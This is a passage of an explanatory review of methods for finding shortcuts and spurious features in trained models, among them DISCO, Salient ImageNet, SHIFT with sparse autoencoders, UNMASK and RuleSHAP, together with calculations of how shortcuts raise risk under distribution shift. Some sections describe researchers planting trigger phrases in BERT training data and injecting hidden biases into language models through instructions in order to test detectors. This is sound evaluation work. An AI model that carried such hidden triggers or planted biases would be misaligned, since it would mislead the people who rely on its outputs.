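For text, software can generate the rules. *DISCO* (Zhang, Setty and colleagues, 2024) describes a three-stage method for finding phrases that push a classifier towards one label.

It begins by listing word sequences that occur often in the training data. For a set of film reviews called Movies, a sequence had to be 4 to 10 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one) and appear in at least 20 reviews. DISCO then measures how strongly each sequence s goes with each label y that the model predicts, using normalised pointwise mutual information:

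NPMI(s, y) = log( P(y | s) / P(y) ) / ( −log P(s, y) )

The numerator compares how often the model predicts y when the sequence is present with how often it predicts y overall. The denominator scales the result to run from −1 (the sequence and the prediction y never occur together) through 0 (no relationship) to 1 (neither occurs without the other). The probabilities come from the model's predictions, not the true labels.

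The scaling lowers the scores of rare patterns. Suppose the model predicts "negative" for half of all reviews and for every review that contains a certain phrase. The phrase's score is 1 if it appears in half of the reviews, 0.30 if it appears in 10%, and 0.15 if it appears in 1%, although the model responds to it equally consistently in all three cases. Because of this scaling and the minimum count, DISCO is least likely to report rare cues, which people are also least likely to find by reading single explanations.

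A high score doesn't show that the phrase affects the model. Reviews that contain "because he's" may simply tend to be negative for other reasons, which the model may have recognised. DISCO therefore moves the phrase into other texts. It collects contexts c that the model finds neutral, meaning that its probabilities for the two labels are nearly equal:

| 2P(y₀ | c) − 1 | < ε

Here y₀ is one of the labels and ε is a small tolerance. DISCO inserts the phrase into many such contexts and keeps the rule if the model's average prediction for the label is above 0.7.

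The phrase "because he's" passed all three stages for BERT, the neural network also used in the hotel-review experiment. In the training data, the phrase appeared in a sarcastic line about a character who is "just oh-so-ironic", and BERT classified the text as negative. DISCO inserted the phrase into a neutral passage about two cartoon characters who swear and entertain the children. This made the passage barely grammatical but no more negative in meaning, yet BERT now classified it as negative. DISCO therefore reported the rule "if the text contains 'because he's', the model predicts negative".

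Zhang and colleagues call such rules causal, and they are in the sense that inserting the phrase changes the model's output. But the output is easy to change on a neutral text, and a phrase that moves it from 0.5 to 0.7 there may make no difference in a review full of praise. Inserting phrases also produces sentences unlike any in the training data, which the model may treat differently from real reviews. The check can't separate spurious phrases from genuine ones either, since "a terrible film" would also pass, and DISCO leaves that decision to a person.

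| Dataset (task) | Frequent sequences | Passed the NPMI filter | Final rules | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movies (is a film review positive?) | 350 | 228 | 154 | 4.2 |
| SST-2 (is a sentence about a film positive?) | 125 | 67 | 17 | 2.2 |
| MultiRC (is an answer about a passage true?) | 547 | 130 | 127 | 7.3 |
| CLIMATE-FEVER (is a text relevant to a climate claim?) | 272 | 79 | 77 | 4.4 |

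The check with neutral contexts removed three quarters of the remaining candidates for SST-2 and about a third for Movies, but only three of 130 for MultiRC and two of 79 for CLIMATE-FEVER. For the last two datasets, the final lists are nearly the same as lists based on correlation alone. All the lists are short enough to read, though reading 154 rules would take a while.

The rules mostly agree with single-case explanations. For the 15 rules with the widest coverage, the team checked whether LIME also ranked the rule's words as the most important in the texts that followed the rule. Average agreement was 0.84 to 0.91 on the three datasets tested, where 1 is perfect agreement. Someone who read many LIME explanations would therefore have seen many of the same words highlighted. The main advantage of the rules would be that software has already collected those words.

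### Recovering planted phrases

To find out how many shortcuts DISCO misses, Zhang and colleagues planted eight phrases in each dataset, four for each label. Most were nonsense, such as "acceptable retrieval conditional". The team varied the share of training texts with a planted phrase (20% or 80%) and how often those texts had the label the phrase was meant to signal (60% or 90%). The table shows how many of the eight phrases DISCO recovered.

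| Dataset | 20% of texts, 60% same label | 80% of texts, 60% same label | 20% of texts, 90% same label | 80% of texts, 90% same label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movies | 0 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| SST-2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| MultiRC | 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| CLIMATE-FEVER | 3 | 3 | 5 | 8 |

The abstract reports a 100% detection rate on MultiRC, which is true only in the last column. The strength of the link between phrase and label affected detection more than how common the phrases were. Some of the misses in the 60% columns may not be failures, because a phrase that goes with a label 60% of the time is a weak clue that the model may hardly have used. Measuring how much the model relied on each phrase would show which misses were failures.

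Even at the lowest setting, a fifth of the training texts contained planted phrases, so this experiment doesn't test the rare cues for which a global explanation should help most.

It is also unclear how much the planted phrases harmed the models. The abstract reports that they caused an 18.8% regression in performance, but the results section describes their effect on test performance as minimal. The larger figure may come from the worst single setting, but the two descriptions can't both summarise the experiment. The test texts contained no planted phrases, so neither description covers what happens when a phrase appears with the wrong label.

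### Four developers without an answer key

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the rules help people. They trained BERT, a related network called SBERT, and an older type called an LSTM on the original datasets, without planted phrases. Four machine-learning developers independently read the rules and marked each one that made no sense or was implausible for the task as a "wrong reason".

The team reports how far the developers agreed, using Fleiss' kappa:

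κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the share of pairs of judgements that match, and Pₑ is the share that would match by chance, given how often the developers used each label. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The developers agreed completely on MultiRC. On CLIMATE-FEVER, kappa was at least 0.54 for BERT and SBERT. For the LSTM on SST-2, it was −0.041, slightly worse than chance. The team blames this on very short rules such as "if the text contains 'n't', the model predicts negative". Such a rule is hard to judge because "n't" appears in praise ("can't miss") as well as criticism ("didn't work"), yet negation is related to negative reviews.

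Kappa can be near zero even when reviewers almost always agree, though. If four developers judged 25 rules, and each marked a different rule as wrong and the rest as acceptable, their judgements would match in 92% of pairs. Chance agreement would be 92.3%, because almost every answer is the same, so kappa would be −0.042. The developers in the study might therefore have disagreed about many rules for the LSTM or very few.

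High agreement can be just as misleading. Zhang and colleagues link the perfect agreement score on MultiRC to patterns such as a question mark followed by two vertical bars. These symbols separate the question from the proposed answer in the dataset's format. Anyone would mark such an unreadable rule as meaningless, so agreement among four people doesn't show that they can recognise a spurious reason that is readable.

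Even if all four developers agree about a sensible-looking phrase, they may all be wrong. Their judgments couldn't be checked, because the rules came from ordinary data in which nobody knew the true shortcuts. The planted phrases were known shortcuts, but the developers never saw the rules from the models that had them. Mixing those rules with the ones the developers reviewed would have shown how many planted phrases they caught and how many genuine ones they wrongly rejected, although nonsense phrases would have been easy to spot.

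The experiment also had no group that read LIME explanations of the same models, so it can't show that rules are better than single-case explanations or that they save effort. According to the abstract, the method saves effort and helps people assess a model's risk on unfamiliar data. The experiment didn't compare the developers' judgements with the models' accuracy on such data, so the second claim is plausible but untested.

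Comparing rules that different models learned from different datasets can help reviewers identify spurious ones. BERT learned from Movies that "this film" signals a negative review, while SBERT learned from SST-2 that it signals a positive one. Both tasks concern opinions about films, and the phrase has no sentiment of its own, so a reader who sees both rules has a much stronger reason to call them spurious than a reader who sees only one.

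### Crowdworkers label the features of ImageNet

The largest reviews of this kind use ImageNet, a public collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) asked crowdworkers to judge features learned by a network that had undergone adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to its images. Earlier research had found that single units near the output of such networks often respond to patterns people can recognise.

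The last layer before the output has 2,048 of these units, too many for people to check for every class. Singla and Feizi therefore ranked them by

importance of unit j for class i = (average activation of j on images predicted as i) × (weight of j for i)

and kept the top five for each class. An earlier method picked the units most closely connected with the model's mistakes, which misses any shortcut that gives the right answer.

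For each unit, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw the five images that activated it most, with heatmaps, and versions of those images that software had altered to activate the unit more strongly. The altered versions helped when a heatmap covered two things. For one unit, the heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, but the altered image exaggerated only the wires. Workers also saw a definition of the class and three typical photographs. They said whether the pattern that activated the unit was part of the main object, a separate object or the background. They gave a reason for their answer and rated their confidence.

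Five workers judged each feature. The researchers counted a feature as spurious if at least three workers chose "separate object" or "background", and as "core", meaning genuine, if at least three chose "main object". The first study covered five features for each of 232 classes, or 1,160 class-feature pairs. The workers judged 160 of these pairs spurious, and 93 classes had at least one spurious feature. All five features were spurious for "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt".

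In a follow-up, Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, extended the labels to all 1,000 classes.

| | First study | All 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of class and feature | 1,160 | 5,000 |
| Judged spurious | 160 (13.8%) | 630 (12.6%) |
| Classes with at least one spurious feature | 93 | 357 |
| Classes with five spurious features | 3 | 15 |
| Spurious features that passed the check | 95% | 86.8% |

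The check in the last row tested whether a unit responds to the same thing in more images than the workers had originally seen. In the first study, five workers compared the strongest and weakest examples among the 65 training images that activated the unit most. The larger study used the top 260 images and stricter questions. In that study, 96.5% of core features and 86.8% of spurious features passed, so about one in eight spurious features may not be a single consistent pattern. The check doesn't test whether the workers were right to call a feature spurious.

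To see whether a standard network used these features, Singla and Feizi added noise to the regions that the heatmaps marked. The network classified photographs of drakes (male ducks) with 95.4% accuracy. Noise on any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, compared with at most 4.6 points for noise on core regions such as the head. In 34 of the 93 classes with a spurious feature, noise on some spurious feature lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some core feature. The workers had therefore identified features that strongly affected a different model from the one they had inspected.

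The workers' task was much easier than finding a shortcut unaided, because software had already chosen the features, isolated them and collected the clearest examples. The workers only had to judge them. A feature's location is also an imperfect guide to whether it is spurious. Singla and colleagues point out that a flame is not part of a matchstick but is good evidence that one is there, especially when glare hides the stick. A unit's status can also vary by class. One that responds to mountains is spurious for "ski" and "marmot" but core for "valley" and "volcano".

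This procedure would miss a feature without a location, and Singla and Feizi give gender and race as examples. The five-feature limit also causes omissions. In the first study, spurious features were more common in fourth and fifth place than higher up, so workers would probably have found more if they had reviewed more features.

### SHIFT: marking internal features and removing them

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) presents a method called SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming), in which people act on their judgements, unlike the developers who read DISCO's rules and the workers who labelled ImageNet. A person reads descriptions of the features inside a language model and marks the irrelevant ones, which the software then switches off. If the person judges well, the model should do better on data where the spurious correlation no longer holds,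 so its performance on that data tests the person's judgement.

Single units in an ordinary language model are hard to read, because each tends to respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the model's internal activity x as a sum of patterns:

x ≈ f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b

Each vᵢ is a fixed pattern, fᵢ is the amount of it in the current text, and b is a constant. Training keeps nearly all the amounts at zero for any given text, which makes the patterns easier to interpret. Marks and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers to rate from 0 to 100 how interpretable such features were. Features that mattered to the classifier in the SHIFT experiment averaged 81.5, compared with 36.0 for ordinary units.

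That classifier used the internal activity of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In its training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. Since gender predicted profession perfectly, no statistical analysis of these labels could show which of the two the classifier should use. The team tested it on a set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

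The software estimated how much the classifier's performance would change if each feature were set to zero, and selected the 67 with the largest effects. For each one, the researchers read the passages that activated it most and the words whose probabilities it changed. They kept a feature that responded to "RN" and "nurse", but marked another as irrelevant because it responded to female-related words in biographies of women. They removed 55 of the 67 features.

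| Classifier | Accuracy for profession | Accuracy for gender | Profession accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After removing the 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After removing them and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| After removing 55 features chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

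The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, so 50% is ideal. The worst group is whichever of the four combinations of gender and profession had the lowest accuracy. Removing the features brought the classifier close to one trained on balanced data, and retraining it on the original biased data almost eliminated the remaining difference.

For comparison, the fourth row shows the result when software chose 55 features using gender labels from the balanced set, which the human readers did not have. The readers' choices gave the same overall accuracy and higher accuracy in the worst group. The researchers also tried to apply SHIFT to ordinary units but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them.

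SHIFT does not require the person to know the shortcut in advance, but in this demonstration the researchers who designed the experiment judged the features themselves, and they knew that gender was the problem. The features were also unusually easy to judge, because most of the important ones responded to pronouns or names. Someone who suspected nothing might still have noticed so many gendered features in one list, but the experiment doesn't show this.

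### Attempts to replicate and extend SHIFT

*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, questions whether the task needed SHIFT. It describes an experiment that removed only the ten features closest to the input, where the model has done little more than look up each word. This raised profession accuracy to 85.6%, most of the improvement gained by removing all 55 features. Removing only the other 45 gave 84%, but accuracy in the worst group was 58.5%, compared with 72.3% when only the ten were removed.

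An even simpler method, deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biased training texts and then training a classifier on an early layer of the model, did better, with 93.7% accuracy overall and 89.2% in the worst group. Anyone who suspects gender can do this with a list of words and no explanation of the model. SHIFT might have an advantage when nobody suspects the shortcut, because its list of features could reveal it, but this task was too simple to test that. The success with gender also doesn't show that SHIFT would work for a shortcut that can't be deleted word by word, such as a tone of voice.

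Other researchers have taken the human out of the procedure. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, gave the reading to a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because they wanted a quick way to compare autoencoders. They scored each one by how much of the possible improvement it achieved:

score = (accuracy after removal − original accuracy) / (accuracy with balanced training − original accuracy)

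The original human-guided SHIFT scored 0.86 on this measure before retraining. The team labelled 60 features by hand and adjusted the language model's instructions where its ratings differed from theirs. Agreement afterwards was moderate, with a kappa of 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, and it might be lower on features not used in the adjustment. The language model tended to miss connections that the researchers saw. But scores with and without its ratings were closely correlated (r = 0.81), so filtering out the features it rated irrelevant changed the ranking of the autoencoders only a little.

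*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) also replaced human judgement, choosing features by their effect on gender accuracy in the balanced data. Using autoencoders specialised in rare concepts raised profession accuracy by a further 1.7%. Choosing features this way requires labels for the spurious feature, so it works only when the shortcut is already known.

A classifier trained on a larger model relied less on gender. On the balanced set, gender and profession point to the same answer for half of the people, the male professors and female nurses. Results for the other half, the female professors and male nurses, show which cue a classifier follows. If the original Pythia classifier was right about nearly everyone in the first half, its accuracy of 61.9% means that it followed gender for about three quarters of the second. When Karvonen and colleagues trained a similar classifier on the larger model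 Gemma-2-2B, its profession accuracy was 86%, so it mostly followed profession, even though both cues fit the training data equally well. To show a clear improvement, they had to reverse the task and remove profession to predict gender. They found that the strength of the shortcut depended on details of training, such as how many examples the classifier processed at a time.

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, did obtain a gender shortcut in Gemma-2-2B, and extended the test to Gemma-2-9B. They compared SHIFT with their own method, CircuitLasso, which uses a simple regression to choose the features that a person then reads. They also tested concept bottleneck probing, in which the classifier can use only how closely a text matches certain concepts. Marks and colleagues' version used 20 task-related words as the concepts, such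 as "hospital" and "dissertation".

| Accuracy for profession | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 69.6% | 70.8% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 72.8% | 77.1% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 94.2% | 96.0% |
| CircuitLasso | 90.5% | 77.5% | 81.5% |
| CircuitLasso with retraining | 94.2% | 95.1% | 96.9% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3% | 90.1% | 94.7% |

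Removing the gender features helped far less on the Gemma models than on Pythia. SHIFT lowered accuracy at predicting gender to about 52% on both, so it had removed the shortcut. But the classifiers then had little else to base predictions on, probably because they had never learned to give much weight to profession. Retraining fixed this. An expert who correctly identifies a shortcut and has it removed may therefore still get a poor model, and could wrongly conclude that the diagnosis was mistaken.

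Concept bottleneck probing did nearly as well as the retrained versions on Gemma-2-9B. In this method, the expert names what the model should use instead of reviewing what it does use. That is easy when the task is telling professors from nurses, but it would be much harder for detecting pneumonia on an X-ray, because radiologists can't put everything they look for into a short list of words.

CircuitLasso was also faster than SHIFT, taking 107 seconds to select features for Gemma-2-9B, compared with 908 for SHIFT. People then had to interpret 59 features for CircuitLasso and 71 for SHIFT, but Yin and colleagues leave out the time this took. At two minutes per feature, it would take about two hours, far longer than the computation.

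## From a detected shortcut to an estimate of risk under distribution shift

Experts who find a shortcut can try to remove it, but often they have to decide whether to use the model as it is. A spurious rule shows one way the model can fail, but how often it would fail also depends on the hospital using it. The DISCO paper suggests that rules help people assess this risk, but doesn't test this. In a simple case, the risk can be calculated in a few lines.

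### What the hospital tag costs

Suppose an inspector has found that the pneumonia model relies on the metal tag, which is on 20% of the X-rays. On 90% of tagged images, the model predicts pneumonia whatever the lungs look like. On the other tagged images and all untagged ones, its prediction is based on the lungs and is right 90% of the time. Among tagged patients, 95% have pneumonia at the training hospitals, but only 50% do at the new hospital.

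Let c be the share of images with a tag, r the share of those on which the model follows it, v how often the tag's label is right, and a the model's accuracy when it goes by the lungs. Then

accuracy on tagged images = r × v + (1 − r) × a

accuracy on all images = a + c × r × (v − a)

The second formula holds because the model follows the tag on a share c × r of all images, and its accuracy on those images is v instead of a.

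| Setting | Images with a tag | Tag's label is right | Accuracy on tagged images | Accuracy on all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training hospitals | 20% | 95% | 94.5% | 90.9% |
| New hospital | 20% | 50% | 54.0% | 82.8% |
| New hospital, more tags | 60% | 50% | 54.0% | 68.4% |
| More tags, same link to pneumonia | 60% | 95% | 94.5% | 92.7% |

The last row shows that a change in the share of tagged images does no harm by itself. More tags raise accuracy as long as the tag still predicts pneumonia better than the model can from the lungs alone. Accuracy falls when the link between tag and disease weakens, and a higher share of tagged images multiplies the loss.

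Overall accuracy also doesn't show which patients the model misdiagnoses. At the new hospital, the model would correctly diagnose 99% of tagged patients with pneumonia but only 9% of tagged patients without it. If 1% of images had a tag, overall accuracy would be only 0.4 percentage points lower at the new hospital than at the training hospitals, but accuracy on tagged patients would still be 40.5 points lower.

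The formulas assume that the model is equally likely to follow the tag whether the tag's label is right or wrong. A real model might ignore the tag mainly when the lungs are obviously clear. If the model still followed the tag on 90% of tagged images at the new hospital, its accuracy on all tagged images would range from 49%, if the exceptions were all sick patients, to 59%, if they were all healthy. With 20% of images tagged, overall accuracy would be between 81.8% and 83.8%, so the assumption matters little here.

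A more serious assumption is that the model's accuracy in reading lungs is the same at both hospitals. If the new hospital's scanners lowered that accuracy from 90% to 80%, overall accuracy would be 74.6%, even with only 20% of images tagged.

### What a rule supplies and what it leaves open

A checked rule can supply three of the inputs to this estimate: the pattern, the model's reliance on it, and its coverage (the share of inspected images that contain it). The share of cases in which a rule holds can greatly overstate reliance. In the example, the model predicts pneumonia for 98.6% of tagged images at the training hospitals, but a model that ignored the tag would still predict it for 86% of them, because most tagged patients there are sick.

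Pasting the tag into untagged images gives a better measure. Under the independence assumption, it would flip 90% of the "healthy" predictions, the same as the share of tagged images on which the model follows the tag. Adebayo and colleagues used this measure, the spurious score. A surrogate's prediction is a poor substitute because its errors can grow when the data shift, as Li's theorem shows.

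The remaining quantities have to come from the new hospital. Counting how many of its X-rays have tags requires no diagnoses. Estimating how often the tag's label is right requires either diagnoses for a sample of tagged patients or knowledge of how staff there use the tags. With 100 diagnosed patients with tags, an estimate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 10 points. This becomes a margin of 1.8 points in overall accuracy if 20% of images have tags and 5.4 points if 60% do.

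A hospital with enough diagnoses could skip the formula and test the model on its own patients. The rule would still help the hospital choose which patients to examine and estimate what would happen if its use of tags changed.

Another option is to reproduce the new hospital's shift on old data with known labels and measure the model's performance there. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) propose this kind of test in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, pointing out that detecting a shift in the data does not show how it affects the model. They treat changes in the population separately from faults in the software that prepares the data, because both can produce the same visible shift. In experiments on real datasets with simulated faults, this separation generally improved the performance estimates.

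In the tag example, an engineer could select labelled X-rays so that 60% have tags and half of the tagged patients are sick, then run the model on them. She would no longer need the independence assumption, but the test would still miss differences she hadn't thought to reproduce.

### Choosing the model that will do better elsewhere

People may be able to choose the safer of two models without a calculation. The 2016 LIME paper that described the wolves and huskies also tested this, using two classifiers that distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. One was trained on the original posts, including their headers. The other was trained on posts from which the researchers had removed many of the words that would not help on new data.

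| Classifier | Accuracy on posts from the same collection | Accuracy on new religious and atheist websites |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Crowdworkers with a basic knowledge of religion saw explanations of both classifiers side by side and chose the classifier they thought would do better in the real world. Each person saw six posts, with up to six highlighted words per explanation. The words came from LIME or a simpler method, and the posts were chosen either at random or by a method called submodular pick. Each of the four combinations had 100 participants.

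All four groups were good at choosing the cleaned classifier, although anyone going by the usual test accuracy would have chosen the original. LIME did better than the simpler method, and submodular pick greatly improved people's choices. The shortcuts were fairly common. For instance, the word "Posting" was in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. There is a 77% chance that at least one of six random posts would contain it, so even the groups shown random posts had a good chance of seeing a fault.

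This is direct evidence that per-instance explanations can help people predict which model will generalise better. But the experiment had no group without explanations, and people only had to rank the two classifiers, not say whether either was good enough. The cleaned classifier still lost almost 20 points on the new websites, and people could choose it correctly without learning of that drop. Header words such as "Posting", like a metal tag, are also easy to reject.

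People who use a model day to day may not know that the data have changed. Chiang and Yin (2021), in *You'd Better Stop!*, studied people's reliance on models under covariate shift, in which the inputs change but their link to the label does not. Shortcuts can cause most of their harm when that link changes. Liu, Wang and colleagues warn that findings about algorithms under covariate shift can fail to hold when this happens, and the same may be true of findings about people.

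Other research suggests why users might notice too late that a shortcut is failing. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019) found that laypeople's trust depends on both a model's stated accuracy on test data and the accuracy they observe. A shortcut inflates the stated accuracy. *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) found that people who get little feedback rely more on a model the more often it agrees with them on cases where they feel confident. A model with a shortcut could agree with them on nearly all of those cases and still fail on the harder ones where they need help.

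### COVID-19 models at outside hospitals

The COVID-19 models that DeGrave and colleagues examined show how much performance a model can lose when it relies on a shortcut that nobody planted. The team trained neural networks in the same way as several published models, using 112,120 X-rays without COVID-19, all from one US hospital, and 408 X-rays with it, mostly from figures in scientific publications. Any difference between the two sources therefore predicted the disease perfectly. The team also trained networks on a second collection, in which both kinds of image came from the Valencia region of Spain, and then tested each network on the collection it had not been trained on.

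| Training data | AUC on new images from the same sources | AUC on the other collection |
|---|---|---|
| US hospital and publications | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Valencia region | 0.995 | 0.70 |

An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, so DeGrave and colleagues describe the first drop as a loss of half the model's performance. The second drop is larger, about 60% by the same measure, even though its images came from more similar sources. Simpler networks lost as much performance. The gap remained when the team counted an outside X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, so differences in labelling don't explain it.

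Heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the markers for the patient's left and right side, the edges of the image and the shoulders. To check the markers, the researchers swapped them between a COVID-19 image and a healthy one, and swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size for comparison. The marker from the COVID-19 image raised the model's probability of disease for the healthy patient from about one in a million to 50%. The marker from the healthy image lowered the probability for the COVID-19 patient only from over 99.9% to 98.7%, though this effect was also statistically significant. A cue can therefore clearly affect a model's output without changing its diagnosis, and an estimate of risk has to count changed diagnoses.

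The drop in AUC doesn't measure the effect of the markers alone, because other features of the images also changed. It may also understate how much the models depended on shortcuts, because some shortcuts still work at outside hospitals. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam there about as well as at their own hospitals, and the difference in patient positioning appeared in both collections. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the performance came from real signs of COVID-19, though they did not measure how much the shortcuts that still worked contributed.

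The researchers measured the loss first and then looked for its causes, so the case shows that explanations and edits can account for a failure, but not that an inspector could have predicted its size.

### Editing a cue out of a text

An inspector who suspects a cue in a text classifier can use the checks in *UNMASK*. One of its tasks is to decide whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the training data, the word "never" often goes with contradiction, but the model may not use it. The method first looks at texts where the cue and the true label disagree, and compares

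P( predicts "contradiction" | contains "never", true label is not "contradiction" )

with the rate at which the model predicts "contradiction" when "never" is absent. If the first rate is significantly higher, a language model rewrites some of the texts to remove the cue while keeping the meaning, and another language model checks the result. The cue counts as a shortcut if removing it significantly lowers the probability of the suspicious label, by at least three percentage points on average.

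The method confirmed nine of the ten candidate cues for BERT and six for RoBERTa, a related model. The cue that looked most suspicious from the data alone, a pairing of "always" or "every" in one sentence with "never" or "no" in the other, was not confirmed for either model.

These counts are not error rates, because nobody knew the right answer for all ten cues. A few other results give an idea of how often the method errs:

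- In a task about toxic comments, it found six of the eight identity groups that researchers had already labelled as possible shortcuts, missing "male" and "female".
- In film reviews, where words such as "terrible" are genuine features, it confirmed none of 13 candidates. A true false-alarm rate of up to about 21% would still be consistent with that.
- A check of 100 accepted edits found that six had changed the correct label.

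If 6% of edits change the meaning, a sound model should change its prediction on them. This could lower the average probability by up to six percentage points, twice the threshold for calling a cue a shortcut. The film-review edits lowered it by less than one point, so this worst case did not occur there. The main version of the test removes co-occurring cues together, so the measured effect is an upper limit on each cue's effect.

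Rewriting a text can confirm that a model uses a cue, but it can't show how often that cue will mislead the model on other data. On a separate test set built so that a shortcut based on shared words fails, BERT scored about 52% and RoBERTa scored 74%. But the cues that BERT used and RoBERTa ignored were mostly about contradiction, not shared words, so counting confirmed shortcuts is a poor way to compare two models' risk.

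### Naming the shortcuts that cost the most

A more direct test is whether the shortcuts a method identifies are the ones that cause a loss. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) ran this test on sound recordings in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*. They trained each classifier on clips in which one target sound always came with another, such as applause with laughter. Software then extracted the parts of 30 clips that mattered most to the predictions, several audio models described those parts, and a language model summarised the descriptions as a short list of concepts.

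| Target and accompanying sound | Recall with the accompanying sound | Recall without it | Related concept on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 94.3% | 86.8% | Laughter |
| Bird, wind | 88.9% | 71.3% | Continuous sound |
| Car, male speech | 89.7% | 76.7% | Male speech |
| Liquid, female speech | 84.7% | 57.9% | Speaking |
| Dog, clock | 79.1% | 79.7% | None |

Recall here is the average of how often the classifier recognised the target and how often it recognised that a clip contained something else. The dog classifier had not learned the clock as a shortcut, and the list correctly left it out. The method clearly named three of the four learned shortcuts. For the birds, where the drop was the second largest, it gave only "continuous sound", and a person would have to listen to identify this as wind.

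The drops only approximate the shortcuts' effect on performance, because the clips with and without the accompanying sound were different recordings. A bird classifier trained without wind also scored about eight points higher on the windy clips, so perhaps half of the 18-point drop for birds came from the windless clips being harder. With only four shortcuts and no human readers, the experiment can't establish a reliable detection rate. It does link a list of named concepts to measured drops in performance, which few studies of explanations have done.

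### Comparing the model across several settings

Data from several hospitals can also provide clues about which features are spurious. Vlontzos, Papanastasiou and colleagues (2026), in *From Training to Deployment*, propose a score called the normalised sensitivity ratio. They choose one hospital as a reference. For every other hospital, they replace a feature's values with values from the reference hospital and measure the average size of the change in the model's output. The score for feature j is

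NSRⱼ = variance of these changes across hospitals / (average change)²

The score is zero if the average changes at three other hospitals are 2, 2 and 2, and 0.25 if they are 1, 2 and 3. The idea is that genuine features have the same distribution everywhere, while spurious ones, such as a scanner's calibration, vary from place to place. When this is true and the model is linear, the score is zero for every genuine feature and positive for every spurious one, provided there are at least three settings at unequal distances from the reference.

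The condition is hard to meet because hospitals often have patients of different ages, and age would then get a positive score even if it were a genuine feature. A spurious feature that is equally common everywhere would score zero. In a linear model, the feature's weight also cancels out of the ratio, so the score doesn't measure how much the model relies on the feature. An inspector would need to measure that reliance separately to estimate a loss.

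| Data | AUC for separating spurious from genuine features |
|---|---|
| Simulated, conditions met | 1.00 |
| Simulated, only two settings | 0.50 |
| Simulated, three settings with equal shifts | 0.32 to 0.58 |
| Bicycle hire | 0.48 to 0.69 |
| Wine quality | 0.44 to 0.63 |

On real data, the score was sometimes no better than guessing. Vlontzos and colleagues emphasise that the best versions reached a precision of 0.75 among the top seven features for bicycle hire, but a random choice would average 0.67 because eight of the twelve features were genuine. They also report that a significance test classified ten of the twelve correctly with four false negatives, which is impossible because four errors would leave at most eight correct. These results don't support using the score to conclude that a feature isn't spurious, though a high score could be a reason to look at the feature more closely.

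### How often rule extraction recovers a planted bias

Rules can also describe a language model's biases if software first turns texts into numbers. In *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Bias in LLMs?*, Sovrano (2025) had five language models explain topics such as climate action. The models rated each topic on properties such as how common or controversial it was, and software measured features of the explanations such as length. Sovrano planted biases by adding instructions under set conditions, such as to answer in one sentence unless the topic was very common.

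A method called RuleSHAP then searched for rules linking topics to explanations. It builds many small decision trees, uses SHAP scores to favour influential properties, and keeps the branches that best predict the output. Sovrano counted a planted rule as found only if an extracted rule matched it exactly. The published averages imply these counts for rules that came first in the ranking:

| Planted bias | Rules ranked first |
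|---|---|
| One condition | 10 of 15 |
| Several conditions that must all hold | 18 of 25 |
| Also including a condition with gaps, such as a rating of 1, 3 or 5 | 12 of 30 |
| All | 40 of 70 |

The results ranged from 5 of 14 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 11 of 14 for GPT-4o. RuleFit, the older method on which RuleSHAP builds, ranked far fewer planted rules first. The exact-match requirement makes these figures pessimistic, because a person might recognise a bias from a rule with a slightly wrong cut-off.

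In other ways, the test favored the method. Sovrano knew which properties to measure, because the planted conditions used them. The full lists contained between 943 and 2,316 rules, but no person had to read them. Sovrano counted only correct discoveries, so the experiment gives no false-alarm rate. A reader who wrongly objected to 2% of 1,000 rules would report 20 nonexistent faults.

### When the search finds nothing

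An inspector may find no shortcut because the model has none or because her search missed it. Suppose she reads heatmaps for 20 randomly chosen X-rays and finds no shortcut. If she would recognise any shortcut that a heatmap showed, she can be 95% confident that no such shortcut affects more than 14% of images. If she would notice it only half the time, the limit rises to 28%. A shortcut that affected 14% of images and behaved like the tag would lower accuracy at the new hospital by 5.7 points, and by more if it were more common there.

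How reassuring an empty search is also depends on its detection rate. If half of all models of a certain kind have a serious shortcut and the search finds 75% of them, a model that passes still has a 20% chance of having one. If it finds only 25%, the chance is 43%. (Both figures assume no false alarms.)

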